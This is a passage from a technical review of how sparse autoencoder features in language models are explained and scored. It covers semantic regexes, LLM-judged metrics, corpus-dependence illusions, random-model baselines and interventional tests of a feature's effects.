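A paraphrase also changes the words that a pattern looks for. If "halt" replaces "stop", a feature for the word "stop" should no longer fire, and the pattern "stop" correctly predicts this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may represent wording. A feature can also stop firing without being outcompeted by other features. If its score drops to zero or below, the ReLU removes it even if it is still among the top $k$. When $k$ is large, the cut-off is often negative.

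A more direct test would run a pattern over ordinary text and look up the feature's score at each false alarm. A positive score below the cut-off would show that the feature was left out because other features scored higher. A score of zero or less would mean the pattern had matched text the feature doesn't respond to.

Changing the autoencoder can reduce the problem. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a feature's score above those of its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. With $k=128$, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts, but it made almost no difference for Gemma 2 9B.

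With a fixed threshold, features don't compete, because each one fires based only on its own score. Gao and colleagues tried replacing TopK with such a threshold after training. When they had trained the autoencoder with several values of $k$ at once, the two versions reconstructed the model's vectors almost equally well. BatchTopK autoencoders also use a threshold after training.

Competition among features may help explain two of Gao and colleagues' N2G results. First, patterns worked better at small $k$, where Huang and colleagues found fewer near ties. Second, precision was slightly worse for TopK features than for ReLU features, perhaps because competition sometimes keeps a TopK feature inactive where its pattern matches. Neither study tested this explanation, and patterns may do better at small $k$ mainly for other reasons.

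## What changes when patterns may refer to meaning?

A pattern that may refer to meaning can describe a category such as colours, or a topic such as journalism, without listing every word. But a program alone can no longer check whether the pattern matches. Boggust and colleagues accept this limitation in *semantic regexes*, a small formal language in which some parts match exact text and others match ideas. Explanations in this language are shorter and more consistent than English ones, but on most scores they are somewhat less accurate than the best English explanations in the same tests.

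### Three primitives and a few ways to combine them

Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component to the language whenever a recurring kind of feature needed one.

| Component | Notation | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
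| Field | `[:field color:]` | words with a related meaning, such as "red" or "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}( )` | whatever stands in the round brackets, but only in a political text |
| Sequence | one component after another | the first followed by the second |
| Alternation | a vertical bar between components | either of them |
| Optional mark | `?` after a component | the component or nothing |

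A feature might fire on "covered" in "journalists who covered the story" and on "covering" in "journalists covering the famine". The pattern `[:symbol covered:]` matches only the first. `[:lexeme cover:]` matches both, but it also matches "cover the pot". Boggust and colleagues therefore add a context, which gives `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`.

The "stop" feature from the earlier examples needs a sequence, such as `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:]|[:symbol won't:]) [:symbol stop:]`, which lists the three contractions. The more general `[:field negative contraction:] [:field adverb:]? [:lexeme stop:]` also covers "couldn't stop" and "can't just stop". Unlike the skip-gram rule, it doesn't match "can't see the bus stop", because "see the bus" is not an adverb.

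Neither pattern shows where the feature fires, because the pattern language has no way to mark it. The match covers "don't stop", but the feature fires only on "stop". A pattern can also depend on later text. Boggust and colleagues give the model that writes the patterns a worked example in which a feature fires on "the" in phrases like "three times the rate". The pattern ends in `[:field amount:]`, which matches "rate", a word that cannot have influenced the activation on "the" because it comes later.

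Semantic regexes also lack the exceptions, backreferences and `\d` of ordinary regexes, so they cannot formally express the rule about "twitter" or the repeated sequence "ab…ab". A writer could still put such conditions into a field, because the text inside a field is free English. One example in the scoring prompts uses `[:field Capitalized Word:]`, which is a condition on spelling rather than meaning.

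### A language model decides what matches

A text search can find a symbol, and a dictionary of word forms is enough for most lexemes. Fields and contexts require judging whether "magenta" counts as a colour or a blog post counts as journalism, which at scale takes a language model. A semantic regex with a field or a context is therefore a structured explanation but not a pattern-based simulator, unlike regexes that run on text without a model.

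Letting patterns refer to meaning brings back the drawbacks of English explanations, including the need to run a model for every test and the risk that the model may make up for a poor explanation by guessing well. In the tests by Boggust and colleagues, the judge reads the whole pattern and a short definition of the pattern language, even when the pattern is a single symbol that a text search could find without error.

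### How a judge scores an explanation

Boggust and colleagues use six scores. A language model acts as judge in five, but for the sixth, clarity, it only writes texts on which to test the feature. Two of the six, *detection* and *fuzzing*, come from Paulo and colleagues. In detection, the judge reads an explanation and a few excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the explanation.

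With 100 excerpts, detection or fuzzing takes fewer than 20,000 prompt tokens per feature. Simulating an activation for every token takes about 105,000 in its most efficient form and 497,000 in the form that works with most closed models.

On 800 explanations of features from Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity: since nearly all activations are zero, simulation mostly depends on finding the right tokens, and fuzzing tests tokens while detection tests whole excerpts. Human ratings of the explanations agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

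Scores for a single feature can differ sharply. One explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, got 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge had to tell marks on a web address from marks on something else, which is easy. In simulation, it had to work out which part of the address activates the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, got 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The explanation described the kind of token but not the contexts in which the feature fires.

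The placement of the wrong marks affects how well fuzzing tests location. In an early version, EleutherAI put them on random inactive tokens in excerpts that did activate the feature, and the judge almost completely failed to notice the errors. Boggust and colleagues instead put them in random excerpts, where the judge can usually reject an example because the topic is wrong.

Fuzzing scores are also sensitive to how explanations are worded. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured what share of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the share was 82% to 93% for detection but 24% to 27% for fuzzing. When the activating examples were resampled, it was at most 18% for detection and 35% for fuzzing. It is therefore much safer to average either score over many features than to use it to judge a single feature.

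The other four scores come from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the score measures how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** the judge rates whether natural texts express the concept, and the score measures how reliably those that do have higher activations than those that don't.
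- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings but computes the average precision of the activations as a detector of the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** the experimenters amplify the feature inside the model and measure how much more often the model's output expresses the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\text{AUROC}-1|$, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The printed formula counts ties as zero, so an explanation whose texts never activate the feature would get an AUROC of 0 and score a perfect 1. The standard AUROC avoids this by counting each tie as half.

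Faithfulness is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength. If amplifying a feature raises the share from 10% to 55%, the score is 0.5. Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the output, not how well an explanation predicts when the feature fires.

The two "stop" rules from earlier show what raises the other scores. Suppose a test has 50 activating excerpts and 50 random ones without the word "stop", the judge makes no mistakes, and all firings are equally strong. Suppose also that texts written from a rule activate the feature as often as ordinary texts that match it.

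| Score | Rule A: "stop" | Rule B: "don't stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.975 | 0.695 |
| Clarity | 0.19 | 0.975 |
| Responsiveness | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Purity | 0.95 | 0.39 |

In this case, clarity equals the rule's precision, and purity, despite its name, equals its recall. This is because Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. Only clarity penalises the rule that is too broad. The detection score here is balanced accuracy, which has the weakness for rare features already described.

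Puri and colleagues found the same pattern in a real feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its explanation was "belt", which had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. An n-gram with a wildcard, "under * belt", would have been more precise.

### Are semantic regexes as accurate as English?

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two ways of prompting for English explanations. Max-acts, which follows Paulo and colleagues, shows the model excerpts with the active tokens marked. Token-act-pair, which follows Bills and colleagues, lists every token with its activation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and judged all the explanations. They tested 100 features per layer from one autoencoder for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer.

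The table compares the average scores of semantic regexes with those of max-acts, the stronger of the two English methods.

| Score | GPT-2, English | GPT-2, regex | Gemma 16k, English | Gemma 16k, regex | Gemma 65k, English | Gemma 65k, regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
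| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes perform on a par with English. They base this on a test of *non-inferiority*, which checks whether one method is worse than another by less than a set margin, here 5%. Semantic regexes passed in five of the 18 combinations in the table: clarity for all three autoencoders, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma autoencoder. They also beat token-act-pair on clarity for all three autoencoders, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 and the larger Gemma autoencoder.

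"On a par" is fair for clarity but overstates the purity of semantic regexes, which score 0.12 to 0.19 below max-acts and also below token-act-pair. With more than a thousand features per autoencoder, gaps of this size are not noise.

If clarity behaves like precision and purity like recall, semantic regexes raise about as many false alarms as English explanations but miss more firings. The patterns may be too narrow, or the judge may misinterpret them, since it handles English well but is given only a short definition and a few examples of the pattern language. Translating the finished patterns into English and scoring them again would distinguish these possibilities.

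The methods differed in more than format. For semantic regexes, GPT-4o-mini received 10 examples with every token above 30% of the feature's maximum activation marked. For max-acts, it received 20 examples, and the threshold for marking tokens was 60%.

A stronger model made little difference to the comparison. Boggust and colleagues recomputed five of the six scores on 520 GPT-2 features with the larger GPT-4o as both writer and judge. Purity rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for semantic regexes and from 0.81 to 0.86 for max-acts.

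Faithfulness, which that comparison leaves out, seems much less stable. On the project page of Boggust and colleagues, max-acts averages 32% on GPT-2 with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4o. Semantic regexes average 21% and 11%, so they score lower than max-acts with GPT-4o-mini but higher with GPT-4o. The feature sets differ in size, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a difference makes the faithfulness row in the table hard to rely on.

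### Shorter, more consistent and easier to read

One advantage of semantic regexes is that they are short. The median semantic regex is 41 characters long, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. For one feature, max-acts produced a sentence about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. Token-act-pair explanations are also in English but are much shorter than those from max-acts, so much of the length of max-acts explanations comes from the prompt, not from the use of English.

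To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five random features per layer of GPT-2 small and had each method explain every feature five times, using a different sample of activating texts each time. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, token-act-pair explanations 12.2% of the time, and max-acts explanations never. Exact identity is a hard test for long sentences, which can mean the same thing in different words. But identical wording also makes explanations searchable. Two features of Gemma 2 2B that both fire on "Advertisement" had the same semantic regex, while their English explanations were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

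Boggust and colleagues also tested the explanations with 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert read three English explanations (from max-acts) and three semantic regexes, all for different features. For each explanation, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

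On 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the semantic regex. One English explanation said that the phrase "expected to" often indicates anticipation. A participant took this literally and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` leaves out the distracting remark about anticipation.

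This evidence is modest because only about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good and never tied, semantic regexes would still lead on nine or more features about 7% of the time. Boggust and colleagues also chose features for which both explanations were accurate, so the study shows how well people interpret accurate semantic regexes but doesn't measure how often semantic regexes are accurate.

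### What the patterns show about depth

Semantic regexes are made of countable parts, so they give a rough measure of how complex a feature is. Boggust and colleagues generated them for 1,000 features per layer in each autoencoder. In later layers, the patterns have more components on average, with fewer single primitives and more sequences and alternations. The primitives also become more abstract, with fewer lexemes and more fields. The pattern for a simple feature might be `[:lexeme run:]`, and the pattern for a more complex one might be `[:symbol born:] [:field location:] [:field date:]`.

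This fits the falling scores of token patterns in later layers. If more features depend on categories of meaning, lists of exact tokens will cover fewer of them. But the number of components describes GPT-4o-mini's explanation, which may not match the feature. A feature with four unrelated triggers needs a long alternation, even if each trigger is a single word.

More complex explanations don't necessarily score worse. Paulo and colleagues found that English explanations of Gemma 2 9B features scored lowest in the earliest layers and roughly the same after that. The decline with depth therefore seems specific to patterns that match only surface form. Detection may also disadvantage early layers, because a feature for a common word gives the judge little to recognise in the excerpt as a whole.

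Explanations that refer to meaning work less well on larger autoencoders, whereas Gao and colleagues found that N2G's patterns worked better on them. Puri and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and the average clarity of their English explanations fell from 0.57 to 0.46. The results of Boggust and colleagues show a similar drop for both English explanations and semantic regexes. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders split concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. N2G doesn't have this problem because it copies words from the examples.

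### Where the patterns go wrong

Some semantic regexes are too terse. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Its pattern, `[:field musician:]`, suggests that "guitarist" would also activate the feature. In the user study, `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write single words like "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because it responds to weekdays within full sentences. The English explanation mentioned "specific events" and led participants to write longer, more successful phrases.

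Other patterns are ambiguous despite the formal notation. The language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit", and GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed both spellings and sometimes only one. The same feature can also have several valid patterns, so different patterns don't prove that two features differ.

Features with many unrelated triggers produce the worst results. An alternation can handle two triggers, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. With more, the pattern can become an incoherent list of words and punctuation marks under a vague context such as "syntax".

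Using one small model, GPT-4o-mini, as both writer and judge adds further uncertainty. It sometimes made grammatical errors in the new language or misinterpreted a primitive, and it is also an imperfect judge of English. When Puri and colleagues compared its ratings with those of GPT-4o on about 288,000 texts, the two models agreed on 93% of the texts without the concept, 79% of those that clearly expressed it and 45% of those that partially expressed it. Newer models would probably be better at both tasks, which could narrow the gap between semantic regexes and English.

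### The case for plain language

Readers don't have to learn plain language, and the models that write and judge explanations can already use it. It can also state an exception or a comparison of counts in a few words. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* says that vagueness is part of what makes English expressive, because people can settle on a more exact meaning in conversation. A fixed explanation doesn't allow this, and the paper ultimately favors structured formalisms.

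GPT-4's natural-language explanations can leave much room for interpretation. One explanation for a GPT-2 XL neuron is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether a question mark counts. Writing this as a semantic regex requires choosing between the symbol for a full stop and a field for punctuation. More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to", and a semantic regex doesn't remove that vagueness, because a field also matches whatever the judge considers related.

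English explanations also do poorly under a strict test. The paper's precision of 0.64 comes from 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and was measured on sentences written to fit the explanations. Recall was measured on texts where each neuron fired, using GPT-3.5 to check whether the active words fit the explanation. Average recall was only 0.50, and average F1 was 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

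The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which limits any correlation, but within that range a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation.

These figures are not comparable with the detection scores of semantic regexes, because the units, the texts and the negatives all differ. The important difference is that the stricter test checks for words that fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron, which random excerpts rarely contain. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address the same weakness for sparse autoencoder features. They search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and use them to refute explanations that are too broad. They also propose their own structured format,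 built from components.

Semantic regexes would make such a search easier, because a program can handle their literal parts. For `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`, the program could find every form of "cover" in a large text and pass only those sentences to a language model, which would decide whether the context is journalism. If forms of "cover" make up one token in 10,000, the model would have to read 100 sentences per million tokens, which is few enough to measure precision at the natural base rate. A pattern made only of fields, such as `[:field musician:]`, has no literal text to search for, so the language model would have to read everything.

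## Does a high score show that the pattern is what the feature represents?

A high score shows that a rule and a feature agree on the test texts. It is a bigger step to conclude that the feature represents what the rule describes. Bricken and colleagues set two conditions for interpreting a feature. A description of when it fires has to make sense on diverse text, including artificial text that tests the description, and the feature's effects on later layers have to fit the same description. A rule with a high score can fall short of this in four ways:

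- It holds only for the kind of text in the test.
- It describes a regularity in the text that would also show up in an untrained model.
- It covers the feature's strong firings but not its weak ones.
- It predicts when the feature fires but not what the feature does to the model's output.

### Perfect on one corpus, wrong on another

An interpretation can depend heavily on the choice of texts, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest activation in each of four collections. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those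 from novels described characters taking out documents and other objects. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's vector space, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the model uses that direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other.

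Links between neurons and single tokens also often failed to carry over from one collection to another. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token showed a steady trend, in which the token became more frequent or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections.

Sparse autoencoder features should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, even if no sentence in it contains what the neuron responds to. A sparse feature does not fire on such a collection. But a rule for a sparse feature can still be wrong in a way that one corpus cannot reveal. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after any negation. In a collection of song lyrics, "stop" occurs 100 times, always in "don't stop", and the feature fires each time. In a collection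 of traffic regulations, "stop" occurs 500 times, 100 of them after "not" or "never", and "don't" does not occur.

| Rule | F1 on lyrics | F1 on regulations |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "don't stop" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "stop" after "n't", "not" or "never" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three rules are perfect on the lyrics, so no amount of further lyrics would show which one is right.

One response is to use a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion because each neuron's strongest examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text. Variety helps less if the score pools all the texts. If the mixture contained 1,900 firings from lyrics and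 100 from regulations, "don't stop" would have an F1 of 0.97 despite missing every firing in the regulations. Reporting a separate score for each source would expose the failure.

### Features that need no training

Sparse autoencoders also find features that follow simple rules in transformers that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

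| Version | Weights of the layers | Vectors for the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | random, as before training began | random |
| Re-randomised, including token vectors | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | random, with the trained vectors' mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding token vectors | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | trained |
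| Noise control | trained | new random vector each time a token occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote English explanations for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder, then judged marked tokens in the fuzzing test, which was scored by AUROC. The three random versions of the model scored about as well as the trained one and well above the noise control. In the largest model, the trained version's scores seemed to decline in later layers.

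The features of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. This spread grew with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. For example, a feature in layer 20 of a random model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation refers to people or entities with authority over something, but a token list containing only "Stark" would describe the examples exactly.

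It takes no learned computation in the transformer to produce such a feature. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions. The dot product of the vector for "Stark" with itself is 1. Its dot products with the other vectors have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.04, and the largest of them is only about 0.15. An autoencoder feature whose encoder vector equals the "Stark" vector and whose offset is −0.5 then has the activations

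$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-0.5)=0.5 \text{ on "Stark"}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.15-0.5)=0 \text{ on the closest other token}.$$

The rule "fires on *Stark*" therefore predicts the feature perfectly, even though the vectors are random. Random layers add terms to the vector at each token, but the residual stream is a running sum, so the token's own vector remains in the sum. In the noise control, *Stark* has a different vector each time it appears, so no encoder vector can pick it out.

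Heap and colleagues also consider sparse structure beyond single tokens. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$ with a sparse $z$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which is still a sum of a few directions. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues didn't test pattern-based simulators, but these would probably be even worse at distinguishing trained models from random ones. A token list works best on single-token features, so patterns could well score higher on a random model than on a trained one, especially in later layers.

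#### Replies and later results

Several researchers replied that the result shows a weakness of the scores, not of autoencoders. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest kind to explain. The commenter adds that Bricken and colleagues had already run a random control in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

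Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. They recommend reporting the scores of a random transformer as a baseline. They also found that only the trained models had features that fire on many different tokens and still score highly. This suggests comparing pattern scores between the trained and random models separately for token lists and for rules that depend on context. A token list that scores equally well on both models is still a correct description of the feature, but it is little evidence of what the trained model has learned.

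Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one baseline for Gemma 2 2B, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Explanations of this autoencoder's features averaged 0.88 accuracy on a balanced test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

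This baseline is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and the encoder was free to learn. A stricter baseline for predicting firings fixes the encoder vectors at random values and lets the autoencoder learn only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so learning the encoder vectors does seem to make features easier to describe.

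Even a feature that depends on training may not be a natural unit of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Llama 3 8B recurred when training started from a different random seed. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data generated from 3,200 known directions of varying frequency. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. In such a case, a rule can predict a feature perfectly even if the feature matches none of the directions that generated the data.

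### What the strongest firings leave out

Many methods build their rules from the texts that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most strongly. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the size of the changes.

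| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters about 7.6 times as much as an average one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. Weaker activations can also have different triggers. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so an explanation based on the strongest examples leaves out the animals.

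These percentages don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoder features. A feature that fires on one token in 2,600 is active on 0.04% of tokens, so the top 0.2% of tokens would include every firing. Setting the feature to zero changes nothing on the remaining tokens, where it is already zero. For such a feature, we need to know how the effect of zeroing it is distributed among its firings.

A rough calculation shows that the strongest firings could still account for very little. Suppose the effect of a firing is proportional to its strength, and the strengths follow an exponential distribution, in which weak firings are common and strong ones increasingly rare. The strongest share $q$ of firings then accounts for a share

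$$q\,(1-\ln q)$$

of the total effect. That is 33% for the top tenth and 5.6% for the top hundredth. If the feature fires a million times in the training data, the 20 strongest firings account for about 0.02%. A rule that Neuron to Graph builds and tests on the top 20 texts could score perfectly and leave nearly all of the feature's effect unexamined.

Bricken and colleagues give a reason not to count all weak firings equally. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong firings matter more. They expect the same in larger models, but on less secure grounds. For their Arabic feature, tokens in Arabic script supply most of the total activation. One could therefore weight recall by strength:

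$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on the tokens that the rule matches}}{\text{sum of all activations}}.$$

If a rule finds 80 firings of strength 5 and misses 20 of strength 1, its ordinary recall is 0.80 and its weighted recall is 0.95, so the missed firings have little effect on the weighted score. If it missed 400 of these weak firings, weighted recall would fall to 0.50. Reporting both numbers, along with scores for separate bands of activation, would show whether a rule fails only on faint firings or misses a second trigger.

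### What the feature does when it fires

A rule for when a feature fires doesn't describe the feature's effect. Two features could both fire on "stop" after a negation, but one could make "now" more likely as the next word while the other makes a full stop less likely. Any given rule would score the same on both. Absorption is a real example, where the feature that fires on "short" also supplies the information that the word starts with S.

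A feature's effect on the model's predictions can also change how one should interpret a firing. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature fires on the `'-` in `5'-TCT`, which is not itself DNA. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. "DNA comes next" therefore describes the feature's role better than "this is DNA", and it explains a firing that would otherwise look like an error.

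*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether GPT-4's explanations identify the neurons that matter for a given behaviour. It swapped the chosen neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as expected. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than random ones. Neurons whose activations correlated well with the target tokens did much better. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Agreement with a simple token pattern was therefore a useful guide to which neurons matter, but only for groups of hundreds of neurons. The paper found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

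Replacing a unit with its simulated activations tests whether the simulator preserves the unit's effect. Gao and colleagues did this for all features at once, while Oikarinen and Weng did it for one neuron at a time. Oikarinen and Weng's score is 1 if the network's loss stays the same on every image and 0 if the simulator does no better than the neuron's average activation. Their best explanations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 but scored only 0.07. The score rose roughly with the square of the correlation, so a simulator with a moderate correlation preserves very little of the neuron's effect. Even a perfect score would show only that the simulator can replace the neuron, not what the neuron contributes.

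### Evidence for the stronger claim

The test texts should include sources that were not used to build the rule, with a separate score for each source. A source in which the feature never fires is also useful, because any activation the rule predicts there is a false alarm.

As a control, researchers can train an autoencoder of the same size on a randomised copy of the model, then extract and score rules in the same way. If these rules score as well on average as those from the original model, the original average is not evidence of learned computation. The control compares whole sets of features because an individual feature usually has no counterpart in the randomised model.

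**Edited inputs.** Ordinary text can't separate a trigger from the things that usually accompany it. If "don't stop" occurs only in lyrics, the feature might depend on the genre instead of the negation. Small changes to a text can separate the two:

| Text | Change | Expected if the feature needs only the negation and "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "Baby, don't stop" | none | fires |
| "Baby, do stop" | negation removed | silent |
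| "Drivers, don't stop" | genre changed | fires |
| "Drivers must not stop" | genre and form of negation changed | fires |

Neuron to Graph already uses edits to build its patterns, but the test needs new edits, including some that put the pattern in unfamiliar contexts. These edits show what makes the feature fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the model.

Researchers can test a feature's effect on the model's output by removing the feature where it fires or switching it on where it doesn't. Bricken and colleagues did both with the Arabic feature. Removing it made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. They also set it to its highest observed value after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". In experiments like this, the model's continuations matched their interpretations of the features. The autoencoder isn't trained on these effects, so they provide independent evidence about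 the feature.

Predicting the effect in advance makes the test stronger. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude an explanation of when a feature fires and asked whether the feature makes a particular token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones the feature strongly favours, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation of when a feature fires therefore contains some information about its effects, at least in a one-layer model, where features act almost directly on the output.

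Interventions need baselines as well. Korznikov and colleagues swapped feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model names without changing other facts. The autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed near random ones scored 0.73, and the ordinary one scored 0.72. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two of SAEBench's metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, are too unreliable to use at their standard settings. For a single feature, a suitable baseline is to remove another feature that is about equally active on the same token. If the two removals change the output in the same way, the effect is not specific to the feature the rule describes.
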